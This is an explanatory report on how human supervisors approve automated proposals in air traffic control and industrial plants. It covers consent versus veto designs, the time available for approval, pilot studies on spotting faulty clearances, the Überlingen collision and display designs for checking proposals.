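# Human supervision of safety-critical autonomous operations in air traffic control and industry: what approval requires

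## Who supervises what in air traffic control and industrial plants

In human supervision of autonomous operations, software runs part of a hazardous process and a person stays answerable for the result. Aviation and the process industries, such as oil refining, chemicals and power generation, have worked this way for decades. Autopilots hold an aircraft's course and computers hold a reactor's temperature while people watch. Software now also proposes actions that used to come only from a trained person, such as turning an airliner or moving a chemical plant to a new operating point, and some of it can carry those actions out. Because a wrong action can kill people, a common safeguard is to have a person approve it first.

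In this report, "supervisor" means the person answerable for overseeing the algorithm during operations, either a licensed controller at a radar screen or an operator at a plant console. Control rooms often give the same title to a shift manager. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assigns that manager the work of watching the overall flow of traffic and looking out for emergencies.

### Sectors, separation and clearances

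Countries divide their airspace into sectors, each with its own floor, ceiling and radio frequency. En-route sectors contain aircraft that are cruising, or climbing or descending well away from an airport. Romania's en-route centre can open up to 15 sectors, with 38 to 50 controllers at their positions at any moment, according to Mediafax's *Câți controlori monitorizează zborurile tuturor avioanelor*. Staff merge sectors in quiet hours and may split one area into five layers when traffic is heavy. Two people run each sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots, while the planning controller agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary.

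Air traffic controllers' first duty is to keep aircraft separated. En-route aircraft must typically stay at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a conflict is a predicted breach of that minimum. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles every minute, or 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore act minutes ahead by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions that give an aircraft a new heading, level or speed.

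*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the choices controllers make. One aircraft needs to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the second aircraft, or turn the second aircraft behind the first and let the first keep climbing. Both are safe, but they differ in fuel use, workload and the traffic the next sector receives.

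Instructors at NATS, the UK's en-route control provider, also teach trainees to leave traffic so that aircraft will stay separated even if they receive no further instructions. A blocked radio frequency or a moment's distraction then does not by itself put two aircraft on a collision course. An algorithm's clearances may lack this property, and a supervisor who checks only whether the aircraft are far enough apart now will not notice.

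### The plant control room

A large chemical plant depends on hundreds or thousands of feedback loops. In each, a device called a process controller compares a measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and moves a valve to close the gap. One loop might hold the base of a distillation column at 110 °C by adjusting the steam flow. Operators seldom move the valves themselves. They choose setpoints, start and stop equipment, and respond to alarms, which signal that a measurement has left its acceptable range and someone has to act. If the pressure in a vessel keeps rising and nobody acts in time, an automatic shutdown system stops the process. This system is one of several protection layers that engineers use to keep a fault from causing an accident.

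Operators can usually stop a plant, although this costs money and both stopping and restarting carry some hazards. Air traffic controllers have no equivalent option, because the aircraft in a sector keep flying and burning fuel. The last automatic defence, a cockpit system that tells pilots to climb or descend, comes into play well under a minute before a possible collision.

### Supervisory control and the stages of automation

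In supervisory control, a term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a person sets goals for a computer, watches the results and steps in occasionally, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment control through its own sensors and actuators. Plant operators have worked this way for half a century, whereas en-route air traffic controllers mostly find conflicts, choose solutions and speak clearances themselves. A new algorithm in a plant therefore adds a layer to a job that was already supervisory, but in a control centre it would take over the controller's central task and make the controller a supervisor of that task for the first time.

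*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the standard account of what software can take over. It separates four stages, and designers can automate each to a different degree.

| Stage | In an en-route sector | In a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar and data link collect positions, levels and speeds | Sensors report temperatures, pressures and flows |
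| Analysis | Software projects flight paths and flags a conflict | Software forecasts product quality |
| Decision | Software selects a heading that resolves the conflict | Software selects a new setpoint |
| Action | Software sends the clearance to the cockpit | Software passes the setpoint to the process controller |

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) includes an older ten-level scale for the decision stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. From level 7 up, the computer acts first and the human learns of it afterwards, though at the top of the scale the human may never learn of it.

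The council's panel argued that actions with riskier and less predictable outcomes should be lower on this scale. It cited the handover of an aircraft to the next controller as a safe candidate for automation because the outcome is fairly predictable. A clearance is less predictable because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

The panel also listed what controllers are bad at, starting with monitoring for unexpected, rare events. This is a problem for plans to make controllers supervisors, because as the algorithm improves, its errors become rarer and supervisors spend more of their time waiting for one. The panel found that controllers are good at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view, especially problems that call for creativity or knowledge from another field. Supervisors who receive finished solutions get less practice at solving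 problems themselves.

### Consent, exception and authorisation

Level 5 on the scale corresponds to management by consent, in which a proposal takes effect only if the supervisor approves it. Level 6 corresponds to management by exception, in which it takes effect unless the supervisor vetoes it. Suppose software proposes turning an aircraft 20 degrees left to resolve a conflict while the controller is busy with a radio call. The aircraft flies straight on under management by consent, leaving the conflict unresolved, but it turns under management by exception even if nobody has looked at the proposal. Which is more dangerous depends on whether a bad turn or a missing one is the greater threat at that moment.

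Consent is the supervisor's approval of one proposed action, given many times a shift and based on the current state of the traffic or plant. Authorisation is a regulator's approval of a whole system for operational use, which the regulator gives once, on evidence of how the system performs over many cases. The two depend on each other. If a regulator accepts an imperfect algorithm because a controller will catch its mistakes, the soundness of the authorisation depends on how well the controller catches them when deciding whether to consent.

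### Alerts and planning tools in service

The automation that controllers use to keep aircraft separated mostly stops at analysis. Alert functions compare projected flight paths and warn of conflicts, and the controller decides what to do. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no operational system automates the controller's decision-making, and that the tools in use predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts without suggesting an action. An April 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives provides for a task force to identify improvements to the controllers' conflict alert system.

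The system that drew most public attention in 2026 was SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, launched it on 21 September for three airports around Washington. The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to routes and schedules. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported at the launch that its purpose is to cut delays, not to improve safety.

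Traffic managers, who balance demand against capacity across the airspace, approve SMART's recommendations. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The recommendations then go to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to apply them. Controllers, not traffic managers, remain responsible for separating aircraft. A poor recommendation would mostly waste time and fuel, or send too many aircraft into one sector, where controllers would have to handle the extra traffic.

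The AI tool does not steer American airliners. "This is not about automating air traffic control," said Phillip Buckendorf, head of the company that built it, in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. Critics have a stronger case when they question how staff review the tool's recommendations. The controllers' union said it had no part in the design, testing or implementation, WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether they can override one that local leadership has already accepted, and whether anyone records overrides. They also cited automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The following week, most Democrats on the House transportation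 committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FAA had managed the safety risks, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

The FAA nevertheless extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. On 1 December its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines and had kept it apart from the systems that controllers use for separation. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, responded to the FAA's assurances by saying that aviation labour groups gave a different account.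 The FAA's published early results are 180 rerouted flights, with an average saving of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These figures do not show how carefully the reviewers examined SMART's recommendations.

### Prototypes that propose or issue clearances

Three European projects go further and automate the choice of clearance. The closest to service is ARGOS, at the Maastricht centre of Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental air navigation organisation. Maastricht handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany. According to Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system is to show the controller the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out on its own.

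Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes two routes to full automation. The first automates one function after another for all traffic, which inevitably leads to a period when software makes most decisions and operators monitor it. Maastricht chose the second, which fully automates simple traffic from the start and then widens the definition of simple. Controllers still handle complex traffic, with decision support. This plan narrows the approval problem but doesn't remove it, because a person or system must still sort each flight into the right category, and a flight that looked simple may become complex.

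The technical requirements relate to the National Research Council's concern about clearances. The software must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 when predicting one minute ahead and 8 when predicting eight minutes ahead, so the margin grows with the uncertainty of the forecast. The ground system sends clearances to the cockpit by data link and compares them with the data the aircraft sends back, which would reveal whether the crew had entered the wrong level. Carvell and colleagues report that ARGOS was not yet in operation in January 2026 and that it relies on hand-built heuristics, not current AI methods. In May, EUROCONTROL (2026) was still recruiting a programmer for the ARGOS interface.

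DLR, the German Aerospace Center, has built a digital controller called DIRC that works with a single human controller. DIRC does some tasks independently, and the two agree on who does what as they work. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* reports that in simulations such pairs handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* gives the same result as 125 percent of declared capacity and says European controllers took part. It describes the aim as single-controller operation, which centres now allow only when traffic is light. In earlier DLR simulations, a lone controller with assistance tools reached 80 percent, and the number of new tools added to the workload.

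The gain is large. Declared capacity is a planning limit that reflects how much work a human team can take on, so a partner that absorbs routine work should raise it. However, a throughput figure cannot show whether the controller would notice a wrong action by DIRC at that traffic level.

Project Bluebird, run by NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a simulated copy of UK airspace and agents to control the traffic in it. One agent, Hawk, follows rules its developers drew from interviews with experts. Another, Falcon, searches for good flight plans by evolutionary optimisation. NATS instructors have begun to assess both against the course that human trainees take. Nobody has settled how such an agent would enter service. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) names two possibilities: the agent runs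 the sector and a controller intervenes when needed, or the controller runs it and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their validation for a sector, and regulators would have to decide whether hours spent watching an agent count.

### A learning algorithm in a working plant

Industry has already gone beyond prototypes. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa Electric and JSR let a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error against a score, run a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Conventional process controllers had not worked on that part of the plant, so operators had set its valves by hand. The algorithm had to keep product quality and liquid levels within limits and make good use of waste heat as the winter weather changed. The plant's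 later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

People approved the algorithm before it went live and then monitored it, without approving each valve movement. So the learning system with the most direct control over a dangerous process runs in a plant, where operators can stop the process. A person still chooses every clearance in air traffic control, where the process cannot be stopped.

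### When approval helps

Requiring a human to approve an algorithm's proposals can make the airspace less safe, because the supervisor may replace sound proposals with dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm makes a million proposals, of which 100 are dangerous. The supervisor catches 80 of those and replaces them with something safe, leaving 20. But the supervisor also rejects 5 percent of the sound proposals, about 50,000, and substitutes their own solutions. If one in 500 of those solutions is dangerous, that adds another 100. The total is then 120, compared with 100 without approval, even though the supervisor caught 80 percent of the algorithm's dangerous proposals.

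The same calculation would give the opposite result if the algorithm were worse or the supervisor rejected fewer sound proposals. It also leaves out the time that approval takes, during which the aircraft keep getting closer. What must be true of the supervisor, the display, the algorithm and the time available for approval to reduce risk?

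## From proposal to consent: the steps, the time and the default

Pressing the key to approve a proposal takes less than a second, but the work that makes the approval worth having takes far longer, and some of it comes afterward. Suppose software predicts that two cruising aircraft, A and B, will meet head-on in five minutes, and proposes turning A 20 degrees to the right. To consent on good grounds, the controller has to notice the proposal, recall the situation around both aircraft, check that the turn is the right goal, check that the system will carry it out as intended, look for side effects, decide, and then watch that the turn happens.

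Much of the evidence on how these steps fail comes from airline cockpits, where pilots have supervised flight computers for decades. Olson (2001) reviewed this evidence for the US Air Force in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*.

### The steps of one approval

A busy supervisor may never notice the proposal. Under high workload, people fix on a few prominent signals and ignore the rest, which psychologists call cognitive tunnelling. Tunnelling may explain the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet in the Florida Everglades, whose crew was so focused on a burned-out landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft slowly descending. Supervisors may also miss a problem when they look at the right display. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was full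 of similar-looking numbers.

Next, the controller has to recall A's level, the aircraft near it and the last instruction to its crew, all of which a controller who had worked out the turn would already have in mind. Some of the relevant information, such as a promise made to the next sector by telephone, may not be on the screen.

The goal itself can be inappropriate or impossible, in the terms Olson and Sarter (1999) use in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. A turn into closed military airspace is inappropriate because it conflicts with a constraint outside the instruction. An instruction to descend to a level above the aircraft is impossible. Checking for an inappropriate goal often takes information the algorithm lacks. In another study in Olson's review, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid when the aid did not account for where hazardous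 weather was heading. Repeating the aid's calculation would not have exposed that problem.

A system can also pursue the right goal but do less than the supervisor expects, do more, or do the task in an unexpected way. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, because a new runway often means arriving from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the original, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those limits, but pilots often do not notice that the computer has deleted them.

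A's new track can also affect other aircraft. It may cross a third aircraft's path ten minutes later, or give the next sector an awkward sequence to manage. It may also leave A heading towards other traffic if the radio fails, which NATS trains its controllers to avoid. Checking for these effects is easy to skip, because the conflict warning clears as soon as A and B are no longer heading for each other.

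Time pressure does the most harm at the decision step. People in a hurry use less of the available information, or use it more superficially, and they fix on one strategy. A proposal on the screen gives them a strategy to fix on, which makes automation bias more likely.

Following up can fail because the supervisor notices a bad result late or does not understand it. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" for a beacon called Rozo. The flight computer instead selected a beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely around as it descended among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise they were off course, and the aircraft hit the terrain. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the mode for climbing away from the runway. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down. They could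 tell that something was wrong but not what, and the aircraft crashed, killing 264 people.

### How much time a proposal leaves

The time the controller has for these steps depends on the geometry of the encounter. Suppose aircraft A and B fly head-on at 480 knots each, closing at 16 nautical miles a minute. If A turns by an angle θ at distance d from B, its path relative to B turns by only θ/2, because B keeps its original course and speed. The aircraft then miss each other by d·sin(θ/2). To miss by 5 miles after a 20-degree turn, A must start turning when d is 5/sin 10°, or about 29 miles. The aircraft close that distance in 1.8 minutes, so a warning five minutes before they would meet leaves 3.2 minutes for everything that comes before the turn.

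| Turn | Distance apart when the turn must start | Minutes before meeting | Left from a five-minute warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 57 nautical miles | 3.6 | 1.4 minutes |
| 20° | 29 nautical miles | 1.8 | 3.2 minutes |
| 30° | 19 nautical miles | 1.2 | 3.8 minutes |
| 45° | 13 nautical miles | 0.8 | 4.2 minutes |

The formula assumes equal speeds, an exact head-on meeting, steady wind and an instant turn. In practice, an airliner at this speed, banked at 25 degrees, changes heading by about one degree a second, so a 20-degree turn takes about 20 seconds and reduces the time budget by about 10 seconds. Aiming for exactly 5 miles also leaves no room for forecast error. If the controller aims for 8 miles, the margin that Maastricht's ARGOS software uses for predictions eight minutes ahead, A must turn when the aircraft are 46 miles apart, which leaves only 2.1 minutes.

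Only part of those 2.1 minutes is available for thinking. As a rough guess, it takes 15 seconds for the proposal to appear and the controller to notice it, 20 for the radio call and the pilot's readback, 20 for the crew to set the new heading, and 10 for the slow turn. That leaves about a minute for recall, three checks and a decision, and a radio call about another aircraft could easily take half of it. In an experiment by Clark Borst and colleagues, controllers worked with advisories that lasted 30 seconds.

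A controller who rejects the proposal has to find an alternative within the same minute. A proposal is also valid only for a limited time. If A begins its 20-degree turn one minute before the aircraft would meet, they pass only 2.8 miles apart, although the same turn would have been sound a minute earlier. The system should therefore withdraw or recalculate a proposal when its time runs out, because a controller who still sees the original on the screen may approve something that no longer works.

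Earlier warning would relieve the pressure on the controller, but forecasts ten minutes ahead are less certain. More of the predicted conflicts would therefore never happen, and the controller would spend time checking solutions to them.

### Pilots who consented to the wrong thing

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter ran the most direct test of whether people can use an approval step. In their 2001 paper, *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them a series of clearances. Every descent contained a different planted problem. In some, the clearance had incompatible goals. In others, the goals were sound but the aircraft's automation would carry them out inappropriately. The experiment also varied time pressure and display design, and the 1999 conference paper describes the display comparison as graphics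 against text.

The pilots often missed the problem, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were particularly bad at spotting implementation problems, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

That last result follows from how pilots monitor modern cockpits. They largely check the indications that should confirm what they expect, rather than scanning all the instruments. If the automation does too little, the expected change is missing where the pilot is looking, whereas an extra action shows up somewhere else. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot who cannot predict the automation's behaviour has no expectation to check it against, so only a conspicuous signal will reveal the error.

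Trust also affected how well pilots detected problems. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots detected fewer problems when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. The first result is easy to understand, since a pilot who assumes that the controller is right has little reason to question a clearance. The second is odd, because distrust should encourage checking. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about what it will do. If so, telling supervisors to be more sceptical would not be enough to help them find more errors.

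The 1999 simulator work also tested a feature that loaded data-link clearances directly into the flight computer and autopilot. Pilots using it were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some reacted late or began troubleshooting an autopilot that was working correctly. Olson attributes this to pilots being less aware of the aircraft's current altitude. Typing in the clearance by hand had apparently helped them keep track of it, so removing a tedious step from an approval can also remove part of the checking.

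The participants were pilots, each responsible for one aircraft. A controller is responsible for many, and so would have less time for each proposal but is also used to comparing several flight paths at once. The pilots' results may therefore not apply exactly to controllers. Planting a problem in every descent probably also made the approval step look more effective than it would be in normal use, because a supervisor of a good algorithm would meet far fewer problems, and people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer.

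### What happens when nobody answers

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study misjudged a proposal in front of them. Such an error can take effect whether the system requires consent or only allows a veto. The two arrangements differ when the supervisor does not answer, because a system that requires consent does not act, while one that only allows a veto proceeds.

| Proposal | Silence under management by consent | Silence under management by exception |
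|---|---|---|
| Sound | The conflict remains | The system resolves the conflict |
| Wrong | The conflict remains | The system carries out the wrong action |

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm makes 10,000 proposals, each for a real conflict, and 1 in 100 is wrong. The supervisor is too busy to answer 1 in 20. Under management by consent, those 500 conflicts get no action. Under management by exception, the system carries out the 500 proposals without the supervisor's review, and about five of them are wrong. With these numbers, management by exception is safer unless a wrong action is more than 100 times as dangerous as a missing one.

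Two things weaken that result. First, a missing action can usually still be taken, because the conflict warning is still showing, whereas a wrong turn may create a problem that nobody is looking for. Second, the algorithm's errors and the supervisor's silence probably coincide, since complicated traffic is hard for the algorithm and keeps the supervisor busy. If half of the 100 wrong proposals were among those the supervisor never answered, the system would carry out 50 of them unseen, and a wrong action would need to be only 10 times as dangerous as a missing one for consent to be safer.

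Supervisors respond less often under exception than under consent, but catching every error takes just as much checking. In the example, the supervisor gives 9,500 answers under consent, whereas under exception a supervisor who caught every error would need only 100 vetoes. Finding those 100 errors would still mean examining all 10,000 proposals. Any large drop in workload must therefore come from supervisors examining fewer proposals or examining them less carefully.

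Olson and Sarter's survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies*, found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts. The most common reason they gave was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. Automation had surprised 78.2 percent of them at some point, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both.

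The pilots' reasoning about unimportant tasks is sound, because a wrong action that goes unnoticed does little harm. Time pressure is a harder case because it makes people worse at checking, which weakens both consent and the veto, and a veto usually has a deadline as well. A designer who switches a busy supervisor from consent to exception is relying on the algorithm for that period, and the safety case should not assume that the veto will catch many errors.

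### Delegation agreed in advance

One option is to decide during a quiet period which tasks the software may take over later. CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a European research project, developed this approach in detail for en-route control. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes, each with an "authority contract" that fixes who may start a task and who can stop it.

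In Manual mode the assistant only watches and informs. In Proactive-Light it offers to take a task and waits for approval, so the controller keeps the task if they ignore the offer. In Proactive-Strong the assistant takes the task, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto. The controller can also reclaim a task until a defined commit point, when the assistant starts to carry it out. After that, the controller has to correct any mistake through normal procedures.

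Software sets the assistant's mode from three scores: traffic, routine task load, and the controller's mental state as estimated from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. Each is rated from 1 to 3 for the present and again for the near future, and the two ratings are combined. With equal weighting, a traffic rating of 2 now and 3 in the forecast gives 2.5. The highest of the three combined scores determines the level of help, but it must stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, so that the system doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. The assistant cannot enter Proactive-Strong mode without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

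The contracts cover only tasks that do not directly affect separation. The assistant may take over a routine change of transponder code, the number that identifies an aircraft on radar. It may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart, and it does not handle any flight in a suspected conflict. The contracts would therefore exclude the head-on turn. Even permitted tasks can become unsuitable, for instance when the controller is deliberately delaying an instruction to keep options open. Software that detects only that the task is overdue would treat the delay as a lapse.

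Veyrié and colleagues refined the design in three workshops with eight experienced controllers, all instructors. The prototype allowed five seconds for a veto. The two controllers who attended the final workshop called this "much too short" and said ten seconds would be better and 15 better still. Two people cannot establish the right figure, but their complaint is consistent with the time budget. A controller who is speaking to another crew could miss a five-second veto window without seeing the notice. In the head-on example, even 15 seconds would use only 4 of the 80 miles between the aircraft at the first warning.

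A controller who loses track of the current mode may also misjudge the effect of staying silent, because silence means "no" in Proactive-Light and "yes" in Proactive-Strong. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg lost track of the autopilot's mode. They tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot took the entry as 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. CODA always displays the current mode and signals every change, and the controllers also asked to see five or six minutes ahead on its timeline. But the switch to Proactive-Strong comes when demand is high, which is when a controller is most likely to overlook it.

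*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a simulation in Madrid in March 2025 in which four controllers tried the system. This version handed over whole flights to the AI and marked them on the radar with a yellow circle. At the low setting the controller approved each handover, while at the high setting the system assigned flights to the AI by itself and the controller could take them back. Conflicts fell during peak traffic, and the controllers' vigilance improved while their stress and fatigue fell. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the AI's flights. The trial was far too small to settle which setting is better, but the workload result is what one would expect if delegation removes tasks and leaves the supervisor responsible for the outcomes.

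### When human and machine give opposite orders

A contract about who may start an action also needs a rule for disagreement. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, both under Zurich air traffic control. Both carried TCAS, the last-resort cockpit system whose "resolution advisories" tell pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

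The controller noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a climb and the 757's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's crew had not answered the controller, who repeated the instruction 14 seconds after first giving it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). This time the crew acknowledged it and kept descending, while the 757 was also descending.

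*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, records how the 757's crew responded, with times to the second. The advisory came at 21:34:56. The crew switched off the autopilot about two seconds later, and 12 seconds after that the 757 was descending at 1,500 feet a minute. The crew told Zurich about their "TCAS descent" at 21:35:19. The two aircraft collided 13 seconds later at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

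The controller's plan and the TCAS plan would each probably have kept the aircraft apart if everyone had followed it. The controller's plan would have taken the Tupolev below a 757 that stayed level, and the TCAS commands would have sent the Tupolev up and the 757 down. People died because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the 757 crew followed TCAS. The collision came 36 seconds after the TCAS advisory, too soon for anyone to negotiate a common plan, and for the first 23 seconds the controller had no report that the 757 was descending.

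The BFU found that the regulations and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It counted this among the systemic causes, along with the Zurich centre's practice of letting one controller work alone at night. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably have concluded that the controller's instructions took priority over TCAS.

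The BFU's investigation report of May 2004 argued that the only permissible procedure was for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and then report the manoeuvre to the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft. The system also protects everyone only if all crews comply, since each advisory depends on what the other aircraft will do. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, had already amended its rules to put the advisory above a controller's instruction, in November 2003 according to MiGFlug. Eurocontrol recognises exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

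Pilots are not asked for consent in that last minute. They still fly the manoeuvre, but under the rule they are not to weigh the advisory against the controller's judgement, because time is short and the manoeuvres of the two aircraft are coordinated. Neither reason applies to a heading that software proposes five minutes ahead, when the controller may have information that the software lacks and usually has time to use it.

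People do not always follow a rule. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's (SAIB) *Final Report no. 2165* concerns a near-collision between a Germanwings Airbus A319 and a business jet on 10 June 2011, more than seven years after the rule changed. A controller's clearance had put the aircraft on converging paths. One crew followed its advisory at first, then went back to the controller's instructions, according to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

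Software that sends clearances by data link could cause the same problem earlier, when a collision is less imminent. If the controller vetoes a right turn just after the system has transmitted it, and radios the crew to turn left, the crew has two instructions that both appear to come from air traffic control. CODA's commit point defines when a veto stops working in the ground system, but the pilots also need to know which instruction to obey.

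## What a supervisor must see to check a proposal

When software proposes turning aircraft A 20 degrees to the right, the screen can give the controller a reason, such as "conflict with B in five minutes". Or it can show where A and B are going, what else is nearby and how much room the turn leaves, so that the controller can test the turn against the traffic. The reason is quicker to read, but it comes from the same calculation as the turn. If the software has B in the wrong place, both are wrong, and checking the turn against the reason won't reveal the error.

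The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed problems largely because they could not predict what the automation would do and got little feedback from it. A controller handling the head-on conflict between A and B would need to see five things to check the proposal before consenting to it.

| What the display shows | What the controller can check |
|---|---|
| The constraints | Whether the turn takes A into closed airspace, or needs a speed A cannot fly |
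| The other aircraft that matter | Whether the turn puts A in conflict with a third aircraft |
| The full plan | When A turns back towards its route, and whether that second turn is safe |
| The margin | Whether A passes B at 5.1 miles or at 8 |
| The quality of the input data | Whether B really is where the software places it |

The first four rows depend on the last because the software usually draws its picture from the same data it used to choose the turn.

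### Drawing the limits of the situation

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design in 1992, originally for process plants. The designer creates a display that shows the limits physics, equipment and procedures place on the work. Those limits apply to both people and algorithms, so a supervisor can judge any proposal by where it falls relative to them, whatever method produced it. In a plant, such a display might show the heat entering a distillation column against the heat leaving it. An operator could then see that a proposed steam flow would supply more heat than the condenser can remove, and could detect a faulty flow meter because the measured heat flows would not balance.

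Designers start by describing the work at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. For an air traffic sector, the top level is safe and efficient traffic, a lower level is the laws of motion that determine whether two paths conflict, and the bottom level is the position of each aircraft. A supervisor who doubts a proposal has to move between levels, for example by tracing an unsafe heading to the aircraft that makes it unsafe, and then to that aircraft's position. Researchers call the connections between levels means-ends links.

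The links between data matter a great deal when a sensor fails. In a 2000 experiment on power-plant displays, Burns found that people noticed a fault fastest with a display that integrated the data very little, but diagnosed it fastest and most accurately with the display that showed the data in relation to one another. A supervisor needs to both notice and diagnose faults, because knowing that something is wrong is not enough to decide which proposals to reject.

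### Building the solution space diagram

The solution space diagram applies this approach to air traffic control. It shows every heading and speed open to one aircraft and shades those that would lead to a conflict. Suppose aircraft A and B are 80 miles apart at the same level, flying straight towards each other, each at 480 knots. The software builds A's diagram in four steps.

1. It draws an arrow from A, pointing along A's heading, with a length that represents A's speed. Two circles mark the slowest and fastest speeds A can fly, so each point between them is one combination of heading and speed.
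2. It treats B as standing still and draws the cone of directions that would take A within 5 miles of B. At distance d, the cone extends arcsin(5/d) to either side of the line from A to B, which is 3.6 degrees at 80 miles.
3. Because B is really moving, it shifts the whole cone by B's velocity. The cone's point now lies where B's own speed arrow would end if it started from A.
4. It shades the part of the cone that falls between the two circles, then repeats the process for every other aircraft nearby. The unshaded area is the solution space.

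If A's arrow ends in a shaded area, A is heading for a conflict, and any clearance that moves the arrow's end out of the shading will resolve it. In the head-on case, if A keeps its speed, the shading at a distance of d miles covers all headings within 2·arcsin(5/d) of A's present one. This is 7 degrees to either side at 80 miles, 14 degrees at 40 miles and 20 degrees at 29 miles. The proposed 20-degree turn is therefore well outside the shading when the warning first appears and reaches its edge at 29 miles, the distance at which A must start turning. Slowing down would not help, because a shorter arrow on the same heading still ends in the shading.

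The controller can see all this without doing any trigonometry. The gap between the proposed arrow and the nearest shading shows the margin. The wider the triangle, the closer the other aircraft is. The controller can also see whether a left turn would work, which helps when a rejected proposal must be replaced within a minute.

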